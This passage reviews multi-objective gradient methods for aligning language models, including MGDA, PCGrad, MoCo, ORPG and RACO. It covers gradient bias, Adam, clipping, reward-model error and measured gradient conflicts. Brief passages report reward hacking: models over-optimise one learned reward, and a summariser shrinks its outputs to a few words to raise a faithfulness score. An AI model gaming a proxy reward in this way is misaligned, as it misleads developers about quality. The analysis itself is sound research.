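MGDA's average update is 5/16 − 9/16 = −0.25, which lowers both objectives to first order, while the plain average of the two gradients gives +0.5. MGDA moves only when the two estimates agree, and when they agree, the sign is usually wrong. Averaging four samples for each estimate raises the mean update to +0.24, which is in the right direction but only about half as long as it should be.

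Liu and Vicente measured this bias on two objectives with 3,000 sample gradients each. They drew 10,000 batches at each of several batch sizes. The bias shrank as batch size increased, and it disappeared when a batch contained all the data.

Other methods have the same problem as MGDA. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, added random noise to the gradients of a two-parameter problem and ran several methods from three starting points. Stochastic MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad each failed to find the Pareto front from some of those points.

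### Correcting the bias

Liu and Vicente increase the batch size during training so that the error in each gradient shrinks along with the step size. Their proof also assumes that a small change in the gradients causes only a small change in the weights. This can fail when two gradients are nearly equal. For example, with gradients of 1 and 1.001, MGDA puts all the weight on the first, and swapping the two values moves all the weight to the second. Chen's proof avoids the assumption by tracking only the length of the shortest vector, which can't change by more than the gradients do.

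Growing batches take a lot of computation. If the batch starts at 64 examples and grows by 64 at each step, the thousandth batch has 64,000 examples and the thousand steps together use about 32 million. In reinforcement learning, each example is a response that the model has to generate.

Fernnado and colleagues' method, MoCo, keeps the batch size fixed and smooths the gradients instead. For each objective it stores a running average,

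y_i ← (1 − β)y_i + βĝ_i,

where ĝ_i is the newest estimate. It uses these averages both to choose the weights and to update the model. If β is 0.05 and the true gradient hardly changes, the average is as steady as an estimate from a batch 39 times as large. MoCo reached the Pareto front from all three starting points in the noisy test problem. For a large language model, however, the method must store an extra vector as large as the model for every objective. Its faster convergence rates also assume that the objectives have bounded values, which is true of rewards between 0 and 1 but not of DPO losses.

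CR-MOGM smooths the weights rather than the gradients, so it needs to store only one number per objective. *Mirror descent method for stochastic multi-objective optimization* (2024) explains that this smoothing makes the weights less correlated with the noise in the current batch. *Safe and Balanced* (2024) uses the same technique in reinforcement learning with several objectives and safety constraints.

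SDMGrad and MoDo draw independent batches because MGDA's weights depend on inner products between gradients, and noise inflates the inner product of an estimate with itself. In the one-parameter example, the true squared gradient is 0.25, but the squared estimate averages 7. The product of two independent estimates averages 0.25. SDMGrad and MoDo use such products to adjust the weights in small steps instead of solving for them again on each batch.

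According to Chen's comparison, the squared length of d(θ) shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for MoCo, MoDo and SDMGrad. Halving the length itself therefore takes up to 16 times as many steps.

Most methods for language models have not adopted these corrections. GAPO, MGDA-Decoupled and RACO compute their weights from the current gradients. RACO's convergence theorem assumes those gradients are exact, although the algorithm estimates them from minibatches. Lu and Jiang say that stochastic MGDA, MoCo and SDMGrad are still designed mainly for supervised learning.

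### Adam changes the direction

The theorems apply to plain gradient steps, but language models are usually trained with Adam or a variant of it. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, which scales down the steps more for parameters whose gradients have recently been large.

Adam's per-coordinate scaling can turn a common ascent direction into one that lowers an objective. For g_1 = (3, 0) and g_2 = (−1, 1), MGDA's update is (3/17, 12/17), which raises both objectives by 9/17. Suppose Adam multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 0.1. The update becomes (3/17, 1.2/17), which still raises J_1 by 9/17 but lowers J_2 by 1.8/17. J_2 falls whenever Adam scales the second coordinate by less than a quarter as much as the first.

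At the first step of training, Adam divides each coordinate by its absolute value, leaving only its sign. The plain sum (2, 1), PCGrad's update (1.5, 2.5), CAGrad's update (0.605, 0.895) and MGDA's update all become (1, 1), which raises J_1 by 3 and leaves J_2 unchanged to first order. The updates differ only at later steps, as Adam's running averages build up.

If the scales are known before the update, MGDA can account for them by choosing the weights that minimise the sum of the combined gradient's squared coordinates, each multiplied by its scale. In the example, this lowers the weight on g_1 from 0.29 to 0.25, and both objectives gain 0.056 after rescaling. Adam's running average of past updates would still be a problem, because a direction that raised every objective a few steps ago may not do so now.

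These methods can still be useful with Adam. Vári-Kakas and colleagues used Adam both to fine-tune their chat models and in the two-parameter problem where MGDA-Decoupled was fastest. Those results are evidence about the methods combined with Adam, which the theorem for plain steps doesn't cover.

### Clipped objectives and partial gradients

Chen's theorem assumes a fixed dataset, which is reasonable for DPO. In PPO and GRPO, the policy generates its own training data, and every update after the first on each batch uses samples from an older policy. Those later updates use gradients of a clipped surrogate rather than of J_i.

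Clipping affects each objective separately. Suppose a token is good for helpfulness and bad for harmlessness, and its probability has risen by 30% since the model wrote the sample. With a clipping limit of 20%, the token drops out of the helpfulness gradient but stays in the harmlessness gradient. If every token drops out of the helpfulness gradient, that gradient is zero and MGDA stops until the next batch, even if the model could still become much more helpful. GAPO's experiments used a limit of only 10%.

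Lu and Jiang found that clipping made little difference to which models showed cross-objective interference. In 19 of 30 unclipped REINFORCE runs and 21 of 30 clipped GRPO runs on MATH-500, one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. Nearly all of these runs used the same two Qwen2.5 models.

One of the unclipped runs used MGDA, and its accuracy fell by 0.42 from its peak. If every update had been a small step along a common ascent direction for the exact objectives, accuracy on the training problems could not have fallen. The decline must have come from noise, the optimiser, steps that were too large, or a difference between the training and test problems.

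Another gap arises because GAPO uses last-layer gradients to choose weights for the whole model. Suppose the last layer's gradients are (3, 0) and (−1, 1), and an earlier layer has one parameter with gradients of 1 and −2. The last layer alone gives weights of 5/17 and 12/17. With these weights, the update across both layers is (3/17, 12/17, −19/17), which raises J_2 by 2.76 but lowers J_1 by 0.59.

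Researchers make similar substitutions elsewhere. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compares methods on image tasks, running MGDA on gradients with respect to the last shared layer's output, as MGDA's original implementation does. PAMA, from *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, replaces the gradients with a bound that depends only on advantages.

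### Errors in the reward models

Even with exact gradients and plain steps, the guarantee applies to the rewards that training uses, which may not match what people want. Suppose the gradient of what people want from objective i is g_i + e_i, where e_i is the error due to the reward model. A step along MGDA's update d changes the true objective by

⟨g_i + e_i, d⟩ ≥ ‖d‖² − ‖e_i‖ · ‖d‖,

per unit of step size. The gain is certain to be positive only if the error is shorter than d. For the gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1), d has length 0.73, so an error 24% as long as g_1 could cancel the whole gain in the first objective.

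The direction d maximises the smallest gain per unit of length across the objectives, so no other direction tolerates larger errors in every objective at once. This tolerance shrinks to zero as training approaches a Pareto stationary point, so even a small error eventually exceeds it. Adding another reward can only shorten d or leave it unchanged, so the guarantee becomes more fragile as the number of learned rewards grows.

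The experimental evidence on over-optimising several learned rewards is indirect. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO tends to optimise one objective at the expense of the others when it lacks highly reliable reward models, in tasks including translation and instruction following. It calls this reward hacking and proposes standardising the rewards, but that would not correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

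GPT-4o strongly preferred GAPO with p = 1 to GAPO with p = 2, but the training reward models showed little preference between them. This disagreement is a clearer sign of reward-model error, although GPT-4o judged different prompts.

Lu and Jiang's experiment on news summaries shows what can happen when the rewards leave something out. During training, the average summary shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Its score for faithfulness to the article rose, since a few words leave little room for mistakes, but its coverage collapsed. This was visible only because coverage was one of the rewards. If training had measured only faithfulness and brevity, both scores would have improved as the summaries became useless.

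## How often gradients conflict, and whether resolving conflicts helps

MGDA, PCGrad and similar methods are worth their extra computation only if gradients conflict during training and a weighted sum handles those conflicts badly. Three groups have measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of different objectives while training language models. Others have compared the methods with a weighted sum, first on older multi-task problems and then on language models.

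### Measured cosines

Fang and colleagues tracked the helpfulness and safety gradients throughout ORPG's 100-step runs on general instructions, and did the same for three reduced versions of the method. In the table, "rebalancing" is ORPG's rule for bringing gradients closer in size when they agree.

| Version | Mean cosine, steps 1–33 | Steps 34–66 | Steps 67–100 | Conflict rate, steps 67–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
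| Plain sum | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0% |
| Projection only (PCGrad) | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0% |
| Rebalancing only | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 12.5% |
| Full ORPG | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 19.1% |

No version had a gradient conflict in the first 66 steps, and the two versions without rebalancing never had one. Over the whole run, the full method used its projection in 6.5% of updates.

The conflicts appeared in the versions that had earned the highest rewards by then. Over the last 20 steps, full ORPG averaged 1.52 for helpfulness and 2.01 for harmlessness on the training scale, while the plain sum averaged 1.15 and 1.74. In the earlier example with three responses, the gradients also agreed far from the Pareto front and opposed each other close to it. The plain sum may have avoided conflicts only because it had made less progress in 100 steps.

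Yi and colleagues found conflicts in a different setting, where a company fine-tunes a model on a customer's data while trying to preserve the model's safety training. They measured the cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient for different shares of harmful examples.

| Harmful share of the customer's data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

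When a quarter of the data was harmful, the cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient stayed negative throughout fine-tuning. But the two gradients were nearly perpendicular even when all the data was harmful. At a cosine of −0.16, a step along the sum of the two gradients makes the model less safe only if the customer's gradient is more than six times as long as the safety gradient, and at −0.05 it must be more than 20 times as long. The customer's gradient can be that much longer early in training, because SafeGrad's safety objective trains the model to answer as the original model did, and the safety gradient is zero while the two models are identical.

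That objective also makes some conflict likely. Once harmful data has changed the model's answers to dangerous requests, the safety gradient pushes them back toward the original answers, while more training on the same data pushes them further away.

Lu and Jiang measured the cosines between the gradients for accuracy, conciseness and clarity in three models. The cosines were mostly non-negative and moved towards zero during training. They conclude that these objectives are only weakly linked.

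### What changes the measured number

These cosines come from different sets of parameters, batch sizes and data, and each of these can change the result.

Fang and colleagues used the gradients of all the model's parameters. Yi and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so their gradients cover only the added matrices. GAPO uses only the last layer's gradients. Gradients can conflict in one part of a network without conflicting over the whole network. Suppose two objectives have gradients of (3, 0) and (−1, 1) in the last layer, and gradients of 4 and 2 for the only parameter in an earlier layer. The cosine is −0.71 in the last layer, but over both layers the inner product is −3 + 8 = 5 and the cosine is +0.41.

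Batch size affects the measured cosine because sampling noise lengthens the gradient estimates. If each objective uses its own samples, the noise doesn't change the average inner product, so the longer estimates pull the cosine towards zero. If both rewards score the same responses, the shared noise pulls the cosine towards the correlation between the two rewards' advantages. The table shows the approximate effect for two gradients of length 1 with a true cosine of −0.5, when the noise in a batch of 10 has an average squared length of 9.

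| Batch size | Separate samples | Same responses, advantages correlated at +0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 | +0.49 |
| 100 | −0.26 | +0.02 |
| 1,000 | −0.46 | −0.41 |

Yi and colleagues drew the customer's examples and the safety examples separately, with a batch size of 10, so the true gradients may conflict more than their small negative cosines suggest. The other two studies scored the same responses with both rewards, so a positive cosine there may partly reflect responses that did well on both. As training levels off, the true gradients shrink but the noise doesn't, so a cosine that falls to zero is weak evidence that the objectives have stopped affecting each other.

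The training data has a more direct effect on gradient conflict, as SafeGrad's results show. ORPG trained on ordinary instructions, where helpful answers are rarely harmful. Training on PKU-SafeRLHF's more dangerous prompts might have produced conflicts earlier and more often.

### Earlier results from multi-task learning

Doubts about these methods first arose in research on networks that learn several separate tasks. Kurin and colleagues compared the plain sum with MGDA, PCGrad and three other specialised optimisers on three image datasets and the simulated robot-arm tasks of Meta-World, the benchmark that includes MT10. They gave every method the usual single-task training techniques, such as weight decay, dropout and early stopping on the image tasks. No specialised optimiser consistently beat the plain sum.

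On MT10 this contradicted earlier results, in which PCGrad far outperformed the plain sum. Kurin and colleagues attribute the plain sum's low score in the original PCGrad experiments to rewards that were not normalised across tasks. With normalised rewards, a larger replay buffer and some regularisation, the plain sum did as well as PCGrad. On the 50-task version, one run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

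Kurin and colleagues suggest that specialised optimisers act partly as regularisers, reducing overfitting. When they removed all explicit regularisation on CelebA, a set of 40 classification tasks, the plain sum quickly brought the training losses close to their minimum and then overfitted. The specialised optimisers overfitted later, much as the plain sum did with weight decay. MGDA and PCGrad can stop at points where the sum of the objectives could still rise, which has an effect similar to early stopping. PCGrad also adds randomness when there are more than two tasks. Kurin and colleagues offer this only as a partial explanation, and they don't rule out problems on which the plain sum does worse.

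Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They trained models to translate English into two languages at once and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which amounts to varying the weights in a weighted sum. The results formed a trade-off curve between the two languages. MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods all matched that curve or did worse. In most runs, the weights these methods chose hardly changed during training, so they were in effect using fixed weights.

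Xin and colleagues doubt that regularisation explains much. They paired French, with about 41 million training examples, with Romanian, which had about 610,000. Regularisation should matter most for the smaller dataset, but the specialised methods gave the two languages nearly equal weights and did worse on test data than a weighted sum with weights of about 30% and 70%.

Many studies that compare methods try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Xin and colleagues simulated such searches from different starting values and found that the best result varied six to seven times as much as it did between random seeds. A difference between methods can therefore look reliable across several seeds even when it comes from the choice of learning rates.

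Computing separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using the same computation for a model four times as deep improved the whole trade-off curve.

The regularisation explanation applies only partly to language models. Image classifiers are trained on the same examples many times, as are models trained with DPO for several passes over the data. PPO and GRPO generate new responses during training, so overfitting is more likely to mean exploiting flaws in a reward model. The points about tuning apply to any comparison.

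### Nine algorithms on language models

Lu and Jiang ran the broadest comparison on language models so far. Five of their algorithms combine the rewards before taking a gradient: equal weights, a Lagrangian method, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, PAMA, and the dynamic weighting of Lu and colleagues. The other four work with the objectives' gradients or their rates of progress:

- MGDA.
- GradNorm, which sets weights from the lengths of the gradients and how fast each objective is improving.
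- Nash-MTL, which treats the choice of an update as a bargaining problem between objectives.
- FAMO, which adjusts weights so that the objectives improve at similar rates.

The study doesn't include PCGrad, CAGrad, GAPO or RACO, so it tests the search for a common ascent direction but not projection.

The main experiment used REINFORCE without clipping on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 100 of which served as the test set. Every reward was 0 or 1. Accuracy required the right final answer. Clarity required a marked final answer and visible steps. Conciseness required the response to be shorter than the average response so far in training.

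A run counted as showing interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than both a noise threshold and 15% of its range, while another objective improved after that peak. Accuracy was the objective that fell in every such run. The table covers the nine algorithms but not COVER, Lu and Jiang's own method.

| Model | Algorithms that lost accuracy | Remaining algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 8 of 9 | PAMA never learned the task |
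| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 9 of 9 | none, though PAMA barely changed the model |
| Qwen3-1.7B, base | 1 of 9 (equal weights) | PAMA never learned the task; 7 improved on all three qualities |

On the two Qwen2.5 models, every algorithm except PAMA lost at least 10 percentage points from its peak accuracy. MGDA lost the most, 42 points on the base model, compared with 14 for equal weights. On the instruction-tuned model, accuracy rose from 48% to between 53% and 58%, then ended below 48%. Tchebycheff scalarisation and the Lagrangian method kept the most accuracy on the base model, at 44%, but their responses were three to four times as long as COVER's.

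Equal weights lost 20 points on Qwen3-1.7B, but this is weak evidence for the more elaborate methods. The curves come from single runs, and equal weights showed no interference on the same model when Lu and Jiang repeated the experiment with GRPO.

Larger models showed the same split. Lu and Jiang trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with either equal or dynamic weights. Accuracy fell from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 51% on Ministral-8B, but on Qwen3-8B it rose from 31% to 80% on one set of problems and from 49% to 95% on another. Three runs of Qwen2.5-7B with equal weights averaged 31% accuracy after 210 steps, with a standard deviation of 17 points. With that much variation between runs, one run per algorithm isn't enough to rank algorithms reliably.

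### Trade-offs and tuned weights

To check whether the other objectives caused the decline, Lu and Jiang also trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on accuracy alone. Accuracy fell by 6 points from its peak, compared with 14 points when they trained on all three objectives with equal weights. Most of the decline therefore came from training on the objectives together.

The three-objective run ended with 36% accuracy, 99% clarity and 97% conciseness, an average of 77%. The accuracy-only run ended with 54%, 89% and 60%, an average of 68%. The three-objective model was less accurate but scored higher under the equal weights the developer chose, so its lower accuracy wasn't a failure of optimisation. However, the conciseness scores aren't strictly comparable, because conciseness is measured against each run's own past responses.

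This moving target also gives the model a continuing incentive to shorten its responses. As they get shorter, the average falls, and the next response has to be shorter still to earn the reward. The Qwen2.5 model's responses shrank from 989 tokens to 113. A fixed limit, such as the 4,000 tokens in ORPG's mathematics runs, removes the incentive once a response is under the limit.

A second comparison used the checkable instructions of IFEval, with three runs per method. It includes fixed weights that Lu and Jiang chose by hand. "Helpfulness" is again the capped word count.

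| Method | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| Fixed weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |

MGDA seems to have reached a different trade-off from equal weights, scoring higher on two objectives and lower on the third. But fixed weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 came within 0.01 of MGDA on those two objectives and scored 0.07 higher on following instructions. Xin and colleagues found the same pattern in translation, where a specialised method reached a point that a weighted sum with other weights could match or beat.

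These fixed weights also gave a higher average over the three objectives than equal weights did, even though equal-weight training aims to maximise that average. The equal-weight runs evidently stopped short of the best policy for equal weights. Better optimisation could therefore still help, even if the problem wasn't the lack of a common ascent direction.

### Interference without strong conflict

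The measured cosines in the mathematics runs were mostly non-negative, so a method that acts only on conflicts would have had little to correct. The local covariance law didn't predict the falls in accuracy either. Lu and Jiang therefore look for an explanation in how the shape of the combined objective over the whole parameter space differs between models.

They use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Let V(θ) be the expected combined score and V_max its highest possible value. The condition requires a positive number μ such that

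½‖∇V(θ)‖² ≥ μ(V_max − V(θ)).

The gradient can be small only if the score is already close to its maximum, so training cannot get stuck in a flat region far below the best score, even if the landscape is curved and irregular. A larger μ means faster progress.

A policy that chooses between two responses shows how μ depends on the model. Suppose the better response scores 1, the other scores 0, and the policy gives the better one with probability p = σ(θ). The gradient of the expected score is p(1 − p), and the expected score is 1 − p below the best possible. At p = 0.5, the inequality holds for any μ up to 0.06. At p = 0.01, the limit falls to about 0.00005, because the gradient is very small when the policy seldom gives the better response.

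For language models, Lu and Jiang prove that the condition holds with a μ that grows with the probability that the model already gives the best response, that response's combined score, and how evenly parameter changes carry over to the logits. The proof assumes that the gradients from the different tokens of a good response reinforce one another. If μ is small or the formula gives a negative value, training can stall at a policy that satisfies the easy objectives but not the hard one. On this account, Qwen3 has a more favourable landscape than Qwen2.5 for the same rewards.

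The account is still a hypothesis. Lu and Jiang didn't compute μ for any of their models because the necessary quantities take too much computation, and a training method they derived from the theory brought no clear gain. Ministral-8B also declined despite its high starting accuracy of 74%. The theorem depends on the probability of a response that is correct, clear and short at once, which could be low even for an accurate model.

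The condition also concerns the combined score rather than accuracy, and a model can improve steadily to the best combined score while becoming less accurate. Response length may explain the fall in accuracy more directly. Qwen3-8B's responses shortened from about 1,900 tokens to 650, while those of the four other large models ended near 100, which leaves little room to work through a problem. It remains unexplained why Qwen3-8B's responses stopped shortening sooner.

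### ORPG's component test

Fang and colleagues separated the effect of projection from that of rebalancing. The versions in the table all keep a separate clipped objective for each reward and differ only in how they combine the gradients. The scores are averages over three training runs and three sets of test prompts. Aligned-MTL is an earlier method that transforms the gradients to reduce conflict between them.

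| Update | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Full ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |
| Rebalancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Projection only (PCGrad) | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| CAGrad | 5.183 | 6.626 |
| Aligned-MTL | 5.065 | 6.501 |

Projection alone scored almost the same as the plain sum because the gradients never conflicted during the PCGrad run. With no conflicts to trigger projection, PCGrad followed the same update rule as the plain sum, and the 0.019 gap in helpfulness is variation between runs. This result doesn't show that projection fails when conflicts do occur.

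The full method, which adds projection to rebalancing, ran into conflicting gradients. Rebalancing alone raised helpfulness by 0.370 and harmlessness by 0.164 over the plain sum, and adding projection raised them by a further 0.026 and 0.045. Most of the gain therefore came from changing how agreeing gradients combine. CAGrad also changes the update when gradients agree, but it did no better than the plain sum, and Aligned-MTL did worse.

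ORPG keeps part of its lead over other methods even when it simply sums the separate gradients. This version scored 6.695 on harmlessness, compared with 6.458 for the best method that combines rewards or advantages before computing a gradient. The gap is about half of full ORPG's lead on this objective. The two methods also compute advantages differently, so the gain can't be credited to separate gradients alone.

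The reward models used in training also did the scoring, as in ORPG's main results. The plain sum might also have caught up if trained for more steps or at another learning rate. Fang and colleagues tested five settings of the rebalancing rule, all of which beat the plain sum, but they describe only one learning rate for these runs. Given how much learning rates mattered in translation, three seeds don't settle whether rebalancing is better than the plain sum.

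The benefit of rebalancing was less clear in mathematics, where a rule checks correctness and no learned reward model is involved.

| Update | Accuracy at 8,192 tokens | Average length | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ORPG | 66.7% | 2,554 | 0.523 |
| Rebalancing only | 65.5% | 2,457 | 0.520 |
| Projection only | 66.2% | 2,448 | 0.527 |
| Plain sum | 66.0% | 2,400 | 0.524 |

Full ORPG was the most accurate by a small margin, but its responses were the longest and its hypervolume was no better than the plain sum's. Projection, which here protects correctness, gave the highest hypervolume when used without rebalancing. The plain sum beat GRPO's 60.7% accuracy by more than five points, so nearly all of ORPG's accuracy lead over GRPO came from how it builds the separate objectives, including its rule of comparing lengths only among correct answers.

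### The reply from unequal weights and opposed data

Chen and colleagues, who developed RACO, argue that conflicting gradients are a particular problem when models learn from preferences. Preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, and the labels for each may be noisy or come from separate datasets. They argue that a weighted sum then favours some objectives at the expense of others, however carefully the developer tunes the weights.

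Unequal weights also make a loss more likely for the objective with the smaller weight. A small step along w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 lowers J_2 if

cos(g_1, g_2) < −w_2‖g_2‖ / (w_1‖g_1‖).

When two gradients have equal length, weighting them 0.8 and 0.2 produces a sum that points against the lower-weighted gradient if their cosine is below −0.25, whereas with equal weights the sum never points against either gradient. Fang and colleagues gave helpfulness and safety equal priority, and Lu and Jiang began most of their runs with equal weights, so both studied the setting in which a weighted sum is least likely to make an objective worse. RACO's advantage over a weighted sum was greatest at unequal weights.

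The measured conflicts are still mild by this standard. The lowest average cosine in SafeGrad's table is −0.16, which is above the limit of −0.25, though small batches may have pulled it towards zero and the safety gradient may have been shorter than the other gradient. A user who chooses weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has also accepted some loss on the second objective. That loss is a problem only if a different update would have led to better results on both objectives by the end of training.

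When no direction improves every objective, MGDA stops, and any other method has to favour one objective over another, as a weighted sum does. The case for resolving gradient conflicts is stronger when the data conflicts and the weights are unequal but the policy has not yet reached the Pareto front. Researchers have also measured these cases least. ORPG's gradient cosines come from a single 4-billion-parameter model with equal priorities, and SafeGrad's come from a company's attempt to preserve existing safety training, with no user choosing between two qualities.
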